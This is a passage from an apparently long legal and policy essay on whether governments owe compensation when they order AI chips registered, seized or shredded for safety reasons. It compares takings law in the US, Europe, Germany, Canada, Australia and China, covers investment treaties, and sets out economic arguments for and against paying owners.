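The table's $1.25 million is based on the assumptions that customers rent the chips 80 percent of the time, rents start at $2.74 an hour and fall by a quarter each year, power and hosting cost $0.80 an hour for every chip, and a buyer would want a 12 percent return. First-year rent is then about $1.23 million, and running costs are about $450,000 a year. Before discounting, this leaves $780,000 in the first year, $473,000 in the second and $243,000 in the third.

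Small changes in these assumptions or in the choice of price index can change the value a lot. It would be $1.87 million if rents held steady and $830,000 if they halved each year, in which case the firm would do better to switch the chips off in the third year. The $2.74 comes from actual transactions in mid-October, while EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same period. Starting from $3.53 raises the value to $1.92 million. An owner's expert will prefer advertised prices, but a willing buyer would care about what customers actually pay.

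On this evidence, an award of about $1.2 million to $1.6 million seems more likely than the $2 million the firm paid. The lower figure is close to the rental calculation, and the higher is the bottom of the range of listings. A good record of used sales could easily move the award above or below these figures. Both figures treat the chips and their servers as one item. If the agency took only the chips, the firm should also claim the lost value of the eight empty servers.

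### The date of the taking

A taking normally occurs when the government gets possession or title. A difference of a few weeks in that date can change how much chips are worth. If resale prices had followed the Ornn index, a $1.4 million cluster would have gained about $300,000 in one month of 2026. The date is less clear when the government orders chips destroyed, since the owner might argue for the day the order took effect and the government might argue for the day the chips were destroyed.

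Compensation is harder to calculate when the government announces a program early. Suppose Congress announces a program in March, when the cluster is worth $1.4 million, and an agency collects the chips in September. Hardly anyone wants to buy a chip that they will soon have to surrender, so by September the cluster would sell for only $400,000. Under the reasoning in *Virginia Electric*, the court should ignore the drop in price that the program caused. But it should count ordinary aging, because the firm could use its chips for those six months. If aging alone would have reduced the price by 10 percent, the firm should get $1.26 million.

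The right to compensation belongs to whoever owns the property on the date of the taking. If the firm sells in June for $400,000, it can't claim the rest of the property's value, and the buyer may collect $1.26 million in September. An announcement that doesn't say how the government will calculate payment could therefore shift most of the money from owners who need cash to speculators who can wait.

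## The law outside the United States

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bind many governments, and the same order to register or retire chips could cost each of them a different amount. An American owner who proves a taking gets market value. European judges mostly ask whether the order puts too heavy a burden on the owner, who may get full payment, part payment, a longer deadline or nothing. Australian law requires payment only when somebody gains from the owner's loss, and Canada's Parliament can refuse to pay if it says so clearly.

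### Deprivation and control of use in Europe

Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property in nearly all of the Council of Europe's 46 member countries, including Britain. It entitles people to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. The state may deprive them of possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law. It may also control how people use their property when this serves the general interest.

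Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention compensation, so the European Court of Human Rights has had to work out when states owe it. A state that deprives someone of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, though the Court accepted in *James v. United Kingdom* (1986) that major reforms may justify paying less than the market price. Controlling how property is used can be lawful without payment.

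Either way, the state must strike a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights, and may not impose an "individual and excessive burden" on the owner. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to these cases lists factors that can affect the balance, including whether the owner had a fair chance to object, how long the restriction lasted and whether a milder measure would have worked. The test is about as open-ended as *Penn Central*. The main difference is that compensation is one of the factors weighed, so a government can sometimes make a harsh measure lawful by paying part of the loss.

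The line between deprivation and control of use is unclear. The Court looks beyond formal title, and in *Papamichalopoulos v. Greece* (1993) it found an expropriation where the navy had built a base on private land to which the owners still held title. But it usually treats confiscation as a control of use, even though the owner loses the property permanently. It classified the compulsory slaughter of infected Belgian cattle the same way in *S.A. Bio d'Ardennes v. Belgium* (2019), after the farm had broken animal-health rules. The Court has often classified permanent confiscation as a deprivation when the owner was innocent and someone else had used the property for a crime. The 64-chip owner has broken no rule and would rely on those cases.

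*Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) is the leading decision on the destruction of property. Police in London seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex. English courts found it obscene and ordered the copies destroyed. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the publisher had permanently lost his property, but upheld the destruction under the control-of-use rule because European legal systems commonly allow the state to destroy things whose use has been lawfully judged "illicit and dangerous to the general interest." Judge Zekia agreed with the result but thought, it seems rightly, that destroying someone's goods was a deprivation on any ordinary reading.

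A government that ordered chips shredded would cite *Handyside*. In that case, however, an English court ordered the books destroyed after hearing from their publisher, whereas a law covering every cluster above 16 H100s would apply without a finding about any individual cluster. The European Court of Human Rights has objected to mandatory confiscation that leaves judges no room to consider the individual case, as in *Yaylalı v. Serbia* (2024). An owner who runs harmless imaging models would want a judge to consider that use.

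In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), police investigating other people kept a man's server for about seven and a half months, although he used it for his work. The Court found a violation and noted that the police could have copied what they needed and returned the server. In *Uzan v. Turkey* (2019), it criticized restrictions that were automatic, inflexible and of uncertain length. The draft treaty's power-off rule has no fixed end, so it would be vulnerable to the same criticism.

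### What Britain paid for handguns

In 1997, the UK Parliament passed acts banning almost all handguns, after a man shot dead 16 children and a teacher at a primary school in Scotland in March 1996. Owners had to hand in their handguns at police stations, and the acts required the government to pay for them.

Owners of large-caliber handguns could choose among three kinds of payment:

- a flat £150 for each gun
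- a listed price, based on average retail prices less about 25 percent for depreciation
- the gun's own market value, which for dealers meant what they had paid for it plus 25 percent

The government also paid for accessories, but only if they were made for the banned guns and had no practical use with legal ones. A similar rule for chips might cover the eight empty servers but not the air conditioning. By early 1999, the government had paid out about £67 million under the schemes, including £22 million to some 1,500 dealers, and expected a final bill of around £120 million.

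The scheme based market valuations on prices from October 16, 1996, the day the government announced its plans. Owners could claim for a large-caliber gun only if they had held it, or agreed to buy it, by that date. A chip program with such a rule would avoid the losses and speculation that an early announcement can cause under American law.

Dealers then took claims for their businesses to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000), a wholesaler that had received £890,000 for its stock sought more for lost goodwill. Handguns had made up 30 percent of its sales. The Court held that future income is not a possession until someone has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. It treated the remaining loss of business as a control of the use of property. Britain had regulated guns since 1920, with increasingly strict rules, so the company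 could not legitimately expect to go on selling any particular type. The Court also noted that compensation at cost plus 25 percent was more than the guns' wholesale value.

In *Denimark Limited and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected claims by 12 businesses and traders. One of them, the distributor Viking Arms, put its lost goodwill at £2 million and its redundant investment at £300,000. Weekly sales at one couple's gun shop had fallen from £2,500 to £250. The Court said national authorities may decide which kinds of loss to compensate, unless their choice is manifestly arbitrary or unreasonable. It applied the same reasoning in *Andrews v. the United Kingdom* (2000) to a small Yorkshire dealer who could claim for his stock but not for the reduced value of his shop.

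Parliament had already agreed to pay for the guns, so these rulings don't show that Britain could have taken them without compensation. In *Ian Edgar*, the payment was one reason the burden was not excessive. The decisions do suggest that an imaging start-up would get no compensation for its lost hospital contracts, which is also the usual American result. But the start-up's expectations would be more reasonable than the gun dealers', because servers, unlike guns, had not been subject to 75 years of increasingly strict rules.

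Domestic British law gives owners less protection. A judge can declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights but can't strike it down. In 1942, British forces blew up oil installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese, much as American engineers did in Manila. The House of Lords held in *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (1964) that the government had to pay compensation, but Parliament retroactively abolished the right to it the following year.

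Owners have an even weaker claim to compensation when a government acts on national security grounds. In 2025, the Court of Appeal ruled that an investor forced to sell under Britain's investment-screening law had no automatic right to the full market value of what it had to sell, according to Casemine's *No Automatic Right to Full Market-Value Compensation for NSIA Divestment Orders*.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights is more explicit, since Article 17 allows deprivation only subject to "fair compensation being paid in good time for their loss." The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it would matter if the EU wrote the chip rules. But Schabas (2015) notes in *Article 1. Protection of property* that the Charter's drafters meant it to have the same scope as the Convention. A government could therefore still argue that shredding chips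 is a control of use.

### Germany's nuclear plants

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees property but lets legislation determine its "content and limits." It also provides that property entails obligations. The state may expropriate only for the public good and only under a statute that specifies the kind and amount of compensation.

Until recently, German lawyers disagreed about whether the state could expropriate property without acquiring it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) settled the question by holding that expropriation requires a transfer of ownership to the state or to someone else who benefits. A law that only makes property useless counts as a limit on ownership. The Court reasoned that property the state wants gone but does not want to own is usually a burden on the public in some way, and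 that its owner should ordinarily accept the loss. It gave the example of a ban on importing dangerous dog breeds.

An order to shred chips would therefore not be an expropriation. But German law has an intermediate category that American law lacks. Some limits on property are valid only if the legislature eases the burden on owners, for example with exemptions, a transition period or, as a last resort, money. When a limit takes away specific property that nobody else acquires, the legislature must consider particularly carefully whether it has to compensate the owner. Judges give special weight to whether the owner is responsible for the problem. This would help the 64-chip owner a good deal, because nothing it has done makes its chips dangerous.

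The case arose from two policy reversals. In 2002, Germany decided to phase out nuclear power and gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce. In late 2010, a new government extended the plants' lives by 12 years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament canceled the extension and set a closing date for each plant. The utilities E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law.

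The German nuclear utilities lost on most points. The Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament could respond to Fukushima without any new evidence that German plants were dangerous. It also held that parliament could take back the 2010 extension of the plants' operating lives without paying for the lost electricity, because the extension was a political decision and not something the utilities had earned. A German government could use this reasoning to defend a chip law that followed an AI accident in another country.

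But the utilities won in two respects. Vattenfall and RWE could not produce all the electricity they were promised in 2002 before their plants had to close. The shortfall was 81,000 to 88,000 gigawatt-hours, or about eight and a half years' output from one plant, and their competitors had no such problem. The Court said parliament must either let them use that allowance or compensate them. It also protected investments that companies made because of the extension, but only those made between October 28, 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. Companies that invested earlier, relying on the coalition's promises, did so at their own risk.

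Parliament's first attempt to fix the law failed. As the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains, the new law was to take effect once the European Commission had approved it or issued a binding statement that no approval was necessary. The Commission's staff sent only an informal letter, so the law never came into force. It would have been inadequate anyway, because it required utilities to try to sell their unused electricity allowances before they could claim compensation, without telling them what terms they would have to accept. The state may refuse to compensate an owner who turns down a reasonable sale, but it must tell the owner beforehand what counts as reasonable. A chip scheme that compensated only owners who had first looked for a licensed buyer would therefore need to specify what price they had to accept.

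The German government settled in 2021. Its *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* says the utilities received about €2.428 billion and dropped all their lawsuits. Clean Energy Wire puts Vattenfall's share at €1.425 billion and RWE's at €880 million, and reports that roughly €2.3 billion of the total was for electricity the utilities could no longer produce in their own plants. In 2016, Clean Energy Wire reported that a German newspaper had put the companies' claims at about €19 billion, so they received around 13 percent of that amount.

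The most useful part of the 2016 judgment for other investments stranded by a change of policy is its treatment of dates and of who made the promise. Suppose a German law guaranteed in 2027 that small registered clusters could operate until 2032, and a firm then spent €500,000 on cooling equipment. If parliament reversed itself in 2028, the firm would have a good claim for the €500,000 but a poor one for its expected profits. A minister's speech in favor of AI would not have been enough to support the claim. A firm that bought chips in 2024 had no such promise and would have to argue that losing its hardware completely was disproportionate.

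That argument would probably succeed if the law offered neither compensation nor a delay before it took effect. But chips age quickly, so on the rental assumptions used earlier to value the 64 chips at $1.25 million, two more years of use would preserve about 86 percent of that value. A German government could therefore avoid most of the cost by waiting, if it thought waiting was safe.

German owners also have to act sooner than American ones. They have to challenge a disproportionate law itself rather than let it take effect and then sue for compensation. American courts usually let the program go ahead because owners can claim payment afterward.

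### Canada and Australia

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms doesn't protect property. Owners rely instead on an old common-law presumption that a statute doesn't take property without compensation unless it clearly says so.

*Annapolis Group v. Halifax* (2022) is the main modern Canadian case on when a regulation amounts to a taking. The company owned about 965 acres of woodland near Halifax that it wanted to develop. It alleged that the city had refused permission while encouraging people to use the land as a park. Canada's Supreme Court voted five to four to let the claim go to trial. An owner has to show that the regulation removed all reasonable uses of the property and that the government gained a "beneficial interest" in it. The majority held that an advantage to the government is enough to meet the second requirement, even if the government doesn't acquire legal ownership. The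 dissenters thought that this changed the law and would expose cities to claims over ordinary zoning.

A shredding order would remove all reasonable uses of the chips, but it's less clear whether it would give the government an advantage. Halifax allegedly got a park without paying for it, while a government that orders chips destroyed gets only a reduction in risk. If reduced risk counted as an advantage, nearly every safety rule would satisfy the test. Even the majority didn't want to go that far, so the owner would probably lose.

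Canada's Parliament could also remove doubt about whether compensation is owed by writing "no compensation is payable" into the statute. *Authorson v. Canada* (2003) concerned disabled veterans whose pensions the government had managed for decades without paying interest. Parliament barred the veterans from claiming that interest, and the Supreme Court held that they had no remedy because the statute was clear.

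Section 51(xxxi) of the Australian Constitution gives the federal Parliament power to make laws for "the acquisition of property on just terms." A law can destroy property rights completely without triggering the clause, as long as nobody acquires anything. The clause doesn't bind the states.

The High Court applied this rule in *JT International v. Commonwealth* (2012). Australia had required cigarettes to come in drab packs covered in health warnings, with brand names in a standard typeface. Tobacco companies could no longer use their logos on the packs and argued that the government had in effect acquired free advertising space. Six of the seven judges rejected this argument because, although the companies had lost something valuable, neither the government nor anyone else had gained a property interest, and better public health did not count as one.

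Under Australian law, requiring owners to destroy their own chips would almost certainly not be an acquisition of property that requires compensation. The owner's best counterargument would be *Newcrest Mining v. Commonwealth* (1997), where a ban on mining in a national park was an acquisition even though the government didn't take over the mines. But the government already owned that land, and the ban freed it from the company's mining rights, whereas the government has no underlying interest in a private firm's server.

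In Australia, the owner has a stronger claim if officials collect the chips and shred them later, because the government would then hold them for a while. The government would argue that it took them only to enforce a ban, and the High Court has excused some forfeitures on similar grounds. German law also requires somebody to acquire the property before there is an expropriation, but an owner who fails that test in Germany can still argue that the burden is disproportionate, while an owner in Australia usually has no other argument.

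Current gun buybacks in Canada and Australia fit this pattern. Canada's federal program pays owners of banned firearms as a matter of policy. If an Australian federal law made owners hand over their guns, the government would find it much harder to avoid providing "just terms," because someone would receive the guns.

### China

Article 13 of China's constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest and requires it to pay compensation. Expropriation transfers ownership, while requisition is temporary. Article 117 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, covers goods as well as land and requires "fair and reasonable" compensation. Article 245 lets the state requisition goods in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics. The state must return them afterward and pay for their use and any damage or loss.

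An agency that borrowed a company's servers to respond to a cyberattack would fall under Article 245. An order to destroy chips fits neither category well, because the state would not be using them. The owner could sue an agency that broke the law, but would have trouble challenging a harsh statute under the constitution, because Chinese courts don't strike down statutes.

In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), which carried the story. investingLive's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres* (2025) adds that officials would review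 more advanced projects one by one. There appears to be no public record of anyone receiving compensation.

The order was probably less harsh than it seems. It didn't require anyone to surrender or destroy the chips, so owners could presumably sell them or use them in privately funded data centers, and American export controls had made foreign chips scarce in China. The projects had also accepted public money, which gave the government a say it would not have over a firm that had paid for its own hardware. The American parallel would be a condition on a grant. The 30 percent line spared the owners who had spent the most from automatic removal, and the developer in Trenton, Ohio, was asking a court for similar protection.

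### Foreign owners and investment treaties

Investment treaties give companies from one country a right to seek compensation from another country's government, usually before a panel of three arbitrators. An American firm can't use them against the United States, but its foreign competitors might. The United States has investment treaties with about 40 countries, but not with China, Japan, Britain or Germany. An American company with a data center in South Korea or Singapore could bring a claim against that country's government under a trade agreement.

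These treaties require payment for direct expropriation, such as seizing title, and for indirect expropriation, which has an equivalent effect without taking title. Recent American treaties require arbitrators to weigh essentially the same factors as the *Penn Central* test. Under those treaties, nondiscriminatory rules to protect public health or safety are rarely expropriations.

Governments have won some large cases with the "police powers" defense. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company that made an ingredient of a gasoline additive claimed about $970 million because California had banned the additive, which was getting into groundwater. The arbitrators held that a nondiscriminatory rule, made for a public purpose and with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*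 (2016), Uruguay had allowed only one version of each cigarette brand and required health warnings to cover 80 percent of the pack. The arbitrators rejected the company's claim, partly because its business there was still profitable, and ordered it to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's legal costs.

Neither company had to hand over or destroy its equipment, so the cases support limits on training more strongly than they support an order to shred chips. A government that seizes property outright must pay for it even if its motives are good. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), Costa Rica took land for a nature reserve, and the arbitrators held that the environmental purpose did not change what it owed.

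Many investment treaties have an exception for essential security interests. Some let the government judge for itself what is necessary, while others leave that to the arbitrators. The exception can cover part of a measure. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), India had canceled a company's right to use satellite spectrum, and the arbitrators accepted the security defense only for the 60 percent of the spectrum that India needed for military purposes. A government that collected chips to prevent dangerous training and then gave 40 percent of them to university researchers could get a similar result.

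The closest pending case concerns network equipment. In 2020, Sweden barred Huawei from its 5G networks and ordered carriers to remove installed Huawei equipment by January 1, 2025, according to Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban*. Huawei said the decision was discriminatory and had seriously harmed its Swedish investment. It filed its claim in January 2022 under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden, according to the International Arbitration Forum's *Huawei v Sweden*.

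Sweden asked the arbitrators to consider its objections separately from the rest of the case. They refused in April 2023 because the objections were intertwined with the merits, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) from ICSID, the World Bank body that administers the case, shows that the hearing ended on December 5, 2024. No award appears to have become public in the two years since.

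An award could clarify how far a government may go when it distrusts a supplier, but it would clarify less about the rights of equipment owners. Huawei sold the hardware to Swedish carriers and mainly lost a market, so its position is closer to Nvidia's under a chip ban than to the 64-chip owner's. The carriers had to remove equipment they had lawfully bought. A Swedish carrier can't bring a treaty claim against Sweden. In the United States, small carriers that removed Huawei equipment could get federal reimbursement.

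A treaty claim can still increase what a government pays. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, brought a treaty claim against Germany over the nuclear phase-out alongside its constitutional complaint. Wilhelm and Grittmann (2016) put the claim at about €4.6 billion. Vattenfall dropped it as part of the 2021 settlement, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The company received the largest payment of the four companies, though it had also lost the most electricity. EU courts have since closed this route to investors from other EU countries.

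Investors can also lose their entire claim. Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor’s 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026) describes a company that China evicted from state-owned land before demolishing its buildings. The arbitrators rejected the €90 million claim and wrote that they were not a "municipal zoning" authority.

### One order in six systems

Suppose a national law gives a firm 120 days to shred 64 H100s that it bought lawfully in 2024. The firm may not sell or export the chips, and the law has no provision on compensation. The table gives the likely result for the hardware in each legal system. The firm would probably not be compensated for lost future profits in any of them.

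| System | How the law would probably treat the order | Would the firm be paid? |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention | Control of use, though close to a deprivation | Probably at least in part, since losing everything may be an excessive burden |
| Germany | A limit on property that needs special justification | Probably, unless the law allowed more time instead |
| Canada | Not a taking unless the government gains an advantage | Probably not |
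| Australia | A loss without an acquisition | Almost certainly not under a federal law |
| China | Neither an expropriation nor a requisition | Only if the government chose to pay |
| Investment treaty, for a foreign owner | Possibly an indirect expropriation, with a police-powers defense | Uncertain; less likely if the law treats all owners alike |

The outcome would change in several of these countries if the firm had to deliver its chips to a government laboratory. Germany would have to write compensation into the law, Australia would owe "just terms," and a Canadian court would presume a right to payment unless Parliament had clearly excluded it. China's Civil Code would also provide for "fair and reasonable" compensation.

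## Whether owners should be paid where the law does not require it

A government can pay chip owners even when no court would require it to. Britain paid handgun owners because Parliament chose to. Congress could pay a firm whose chips lose a fifth of their value under an inference-only rule, or one that must shred its chips when courts don't consider that a taking. Whether it should depends on what is fair to owners and on how the prospect of payment changes what people buy and what governments do. The case for paying is strong for a small owner who had no warning, and much weaker for a large cloud company that had ample warning.

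### Michelman's test

Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, proposed what is still the best-known test for deciding when to pay. He thought courts could not do this job well by themselves, and that legislatures and agencies were neglecting their share of it. His test compares three amounts:

- the net gain: what the people who benefit from a measure would pay to have it, minus what the people who lose would demand before agreeing to it
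- the settlement cost: the time, effort and money it takes to work out who gets how much, including for everyone else whose claim officials can't easily tell apart
- the demoralization cost: the distress of unpaid owners and their sympathizers, plus the production that society loses because they, and others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less

A government that goes ahead with the measure has to bear either the settlement cost or the demoralization cost, so it should choose the smaller, compensating owners whenever the settlement cost is lower. If the measure's net gain is less than the smaller cost, the government should drop it. The compensation itself is not a cost in this test because it only moves money from taxpayers to owners.

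Suppose an order would make 500 small owners shred their chips. (All figures here are invented.) The reduction in risk is worth $500 million to the public, and the owners would want $300 million to agree, so the net gain is $200 million. Settling the claims would cost $30 million. Leaving the owners unpaid would cost $80 million, mostly because other firms would invest less. The government should pay here, because society would be $170 million better off if it pays and $120 million better off if it doesn't. The table shows how other figures would change the answer.

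| Invented case | Net gain | Settlement cost | Demoralization cost | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $200 million | $30 million | $80 million | Go ahead and pay |
| Claims are hard to value | $200 million | $120 million | $80 million | Go ahead without paying |
| Public would pay only $320 million | $20 million | $30 million | $80 million | Drop the order |

Michelman's definitions leave out the cost of raising taxes. If each dollar of tax discourages 20 cents' worth of useful activity, a $300 million payment costs society another $60 million. In the original case, this would raise the total cost of paying to $90 million, and the government would do better not to pay.

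The net gain also depends on what owners have already bought. Shavell (2008) pointed out that past compliance with an old rule can reduce the benefit of changing it. If a cluster has a year of useful work left, fitting it with new monitoring hardware could easily cost more than a year of lower risk is worth. That would be a reason to exempt the cluster, regardless of who would pay for the hardware.

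Demoralization is the hardest amount to measure. Michelman wrote that asking owners wouldn't help because they wouldn't know the answer and would have reasons to hide it if they did. He looked instead for circumstances that would make people feel exploited. He reasoned that people can live with the risk of accidents, but when a majority deliberately imposes a loss on them, they may fear that the majority will single them out again. The fear should be worst when the loss is large, falls on a few people with little political influence, would be easy to compensate, and comes from a measure of doubtful value. He left open whether people react this way.

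Michelman considered physical invasion a poor guide to fairness, because a reasonable owner cares about the size of the loss. A legislature that accepted this reasoning would not copy the courts' categories. Courts may treat a government camera on a server room wall as a physical taking but weigh a long shutdown under the *Penn Central* test, even though the shutdown causes the larger loss and so deserves payment far more than the camera does.

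Michelman noticed that, under the test, officials should not pay for a loss they can keep secret, because few people will be demoralized by it. This would apply to a classified chip program. The law review article *Uncompensated Takings* treats the problem as a reason to doubt that the test is about justice at all. Michelman responded by offering a separate fairness test, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Under this second test, refusing to pay is fair if the owner should be able to see that consistently refusing in such cases leaves people like them with less risk in the long run than consistently paying would. A small firm could hardly accept that about losing all its chips, but it could accept it about minor monitoring costs, since a government that had to settle every such claim would give up many useful rules.

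### The case against full payment

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, showed that full payment can lead owners to invest too much in property that the government may take. If the government's decision doesn't depend on how owners use their land, it is efficient to pay them nothing and inefficient to pay them in full. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, made a similar argument about legal change in general. Businesses already bear the risk that a new technology will make their equipment worthless, and he thought the risk of a new law was much the same. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compared payment to flood relief, which leads people to build too much on a flood plain if it covers every loss.

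Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm can buy AI chips in batches of 16 for $480,000 a batch. Each batch would add less value than the one before. The firm thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the government will order the chips destroyed just after the firm buys them. Full payment means getting the purchase price back.

| Batch | Earnings if no order comes | Average earnings, given the risk | Buys if it expects no payment? | Buys if it expects full payment? |
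|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200,000 | $720,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $900,000 | $540,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $700,000 | $420,000 | No | Yes |
| 4 | $550,000 | $330,000 | No | Yes |

A firm that expects no compensation buys 32 chips, because a third batch would earn less on average than it costs. A firm that expects full compensation buys 64, because it can ignore the risk of an order that would refund its money. The extra 32 chips cost $960,000 and earn $750,000 on average, so society loses $210,000. The government also has 32 more chips to find and destroy.

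The result depends heavily on the 40 percent. The firm would give up the fourth batch only if it put the chance of an order without compensation above about 13 percent, and probably few buyers in 2024 thought the risk was that high. Paying them now would not change what they bought then. Kaplow replies that people learn from what governments do, so a government should judge a payment policy as if everyone had known about it beforehand. If Congress paid for H100s in 2027, buyers of the next worrying technology would expect the same. That is a good reason not to promise payment for future purchases, but a weaker reason to refuse to pay people who couldn't have seen the order coming.

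It's also unclear how much waste compensation would cause. *Uncompensated Takings* says that critics of compensation have hardly tried to measure it, and argues that it is probably negligible. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli 2007) presents a model in which the compensation rule does not affect investment. But the landowners in that model also authorize the government's purchases, whereas chip owners are a tiny share of voters.

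Kaplow's point about gains is harder to answer. New laws make some owners richer, as when a production ban raises chip prices, and nobody expects them to give the money back. Compensating owners for every loss while letting them keep every gain would favor them at taxpayers' expense.

### What can go wrong when governments don't pay

The usual reply is that officials who don't have to pay will treat other people's property as free. An agency might confiscate chips worth $2 million for a safety benefit worth $1 million. Economists call this fiscal illusion, and Blume and colleagues accepted that it could justify paying owners more.

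Kaplow doubts that compensation is such a simple remedy. Officials don't personally receive the benefits of a rule either, so an agency that had to bear all of the rule's costs might regulate too little. Payment could also increase confiscation by quieting owners who would otherwise object. The Vermont Law Review article *Economic Implications of Takings* cites American farm policy as evidence that regulation tends to expand when owners are paid.

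The evidence on whether having to pay compensation restrains governments is thin and mixed. Cordes and Weisbrod, whose 1979 study Kaplow cites, found that federal highway money tended to shift toward states with lower compensation requirements, which suggests that cost matters. *Uncompensated Takings* cites work by Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky (2016) suggesting that governments respond more to politics than to budgets when they take property. An agency that feared an AI catastrophe would probably worry about its budget even less than a highway department does. Having to pay might still make it consider more carefully whether to set a threshold at 16 H100s or 64.

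The lack of insurance is a better argument for paying small owners. Kaplow's case depends on owners being able to insure themselves or spread their losses among many investors. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, found that no private market insures against legal change, mainly because insurers can't work out what to charge. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fire from past fires, but it has no past chip confiscations to study. A large company can manage without insurance because its shareholders have other investments, but the founder of a small company may have most of her savings in it.

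Unpaid owners can also fight a measure politically, and payment may win them over. Kaplow objects that payment can just as easily buy support for bad laws, and that it rewards companies for lobbying. The political argument also favors paying large companies, which are best able to block a chip law but have the weakest claim to sympathy. Small owners have little influence in Congress, though they can more easily hide a few servers.

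*Uncompensated Takings* would require payment even if everyone could buy insurance, because whoever benefits from taking something should pay for it. A customer who steals a carton of milk has wronged the shopkeeper even if the shopkeeper's insurer covers the loss. This argument is persuasive when the government keeps the chips and uses them. When the government has them shredded, the public gets only safety, and the argument depends on whether the owner was endangering anyone. Michelman likewise saw no claim to payment when a city closes a brickworks newly opened beside homes, because its owner took something from the neighbors. That reason does not apply to the 64-chip owner, who has taken nothing from anyone.

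### A cloud giant and a small laboratory

Suppose a government orders a cloud company to destroy $10 billion worth of chips and a small medical-imaging firm to destroy $1.4 million worth, and the law does not require it to compensate either. If the cloud company is worth $2 trillion, it loses half a percent of its value. A saver with $50,000 in a fund that has 5 percent of its money in the cloud company loses about $12.50. If the small firm's total assets are $3 million, it loses nearly half of them and may have to close.

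The two owners also had different amounts of warning. Michelman was outraged by *Hadacheck*, the Los Angeles brickyard case, because the owner had set up far from any neighbors before the city grew around him. Michelman had little sympathy for someone who buys scenic land while the public is debating a ban on building there, because the price should already reflect the risk. A cloud company buying chips in late 2026 is more like the land buyer than the brickyard owner. By then, the registry idea from Scher and Thiergart and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues were public, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), published that July, had surveyed ways to track chips and enforce limits on them. A company with its own policy staff almost certainly knew about this work, but a university laboratory that bought three servers in 2024 to study proteins very likely did not.

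The company can fairly reply that it got no discount. H100 rents rose for much of 2026, so people in the market don't seem to have expected confiscation. Kaplow would probably say that a buyer who sees a risk and pays full price anyway has made a bad bet. But Michelman cautioned against giving warnings too much weight. He gives the example of an official who spends a decade discouraging construction along a planned highway so that the land will stay cheap. If talk of confiscation could cancel owners' claims, governments would have an incentive to keep talking about it. A researcher's proposal should therefore count for much less as a warning than a bill close to passing.

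Even so, the company's claim is weak for other reasons. It can lobby for concessions that a laboratory could not get, and it might even profit from the wider scheme if the laboratory had to move its chips and pay the company to host them.

The two owners' demoralization also matters differently. A government trying to halt dangerous AI development partly wants the company to buy fewer chips afterward, but it should worry if a hospital supplier sees what happened to the imaging firm and decides not to invest in expensive equipment of any kind.

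A government that is free to choose should therefore pay the small firm and the laboratory for chips they bought with no warning of controls, at least when they lose most of the chips' value. It should usually not pay the company for chips it bought once controls were a serious prospect. The case for paying for the company's older chips is less clear, because the company had no more warning than anyone else but can bear the loss far more easily.

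### Facts that would change the answer

Kaplow notes that nonprofit organizations can bear risk much as widely held companies do. A university with a $10 billion endowment could replace three servers without much trouble, even if its laboratory could not afford to, so its claim to compensation would rest on the lack of warning, not on hardship. A small college that had spent its whole research budget on the servers could argue both hardship and lack of warning.

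The comparison could reverse depending on when and why each owner invested. If the laboratory knew about a proposed ban and bought its chips a week before the final vote, it took the same gamble as the buyer of scenic land. If the cloud company built a cluster because of a written government promise, it would deserve compensation for what it spent, like the German utilities that invested because of the 2010 extension.

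If insurers learned to price the risk and sold coverage that small firms could afford, a firm that turned it down would have a much weaker claim to compensation from taxpayers.

Some losses are too small to justify compensation. If a reporting rule costs a laboratory $5,000 and processing its claim would cost $20,000, the government should not pay, however little warning the laboratory had.

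## How the duty to pay shapes the design and cost of a scheme

Buying every AI chip in the United States would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Leaving chips with their owners, monitoring large sites and paying small owners to move would probably cost around $13 billion over three years, and the government would be less likely to lose in court. The main drawback is that most ways of reducing the cost let owners keep using unmonitored chips for longer.

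### Three laws that settled payment in advance

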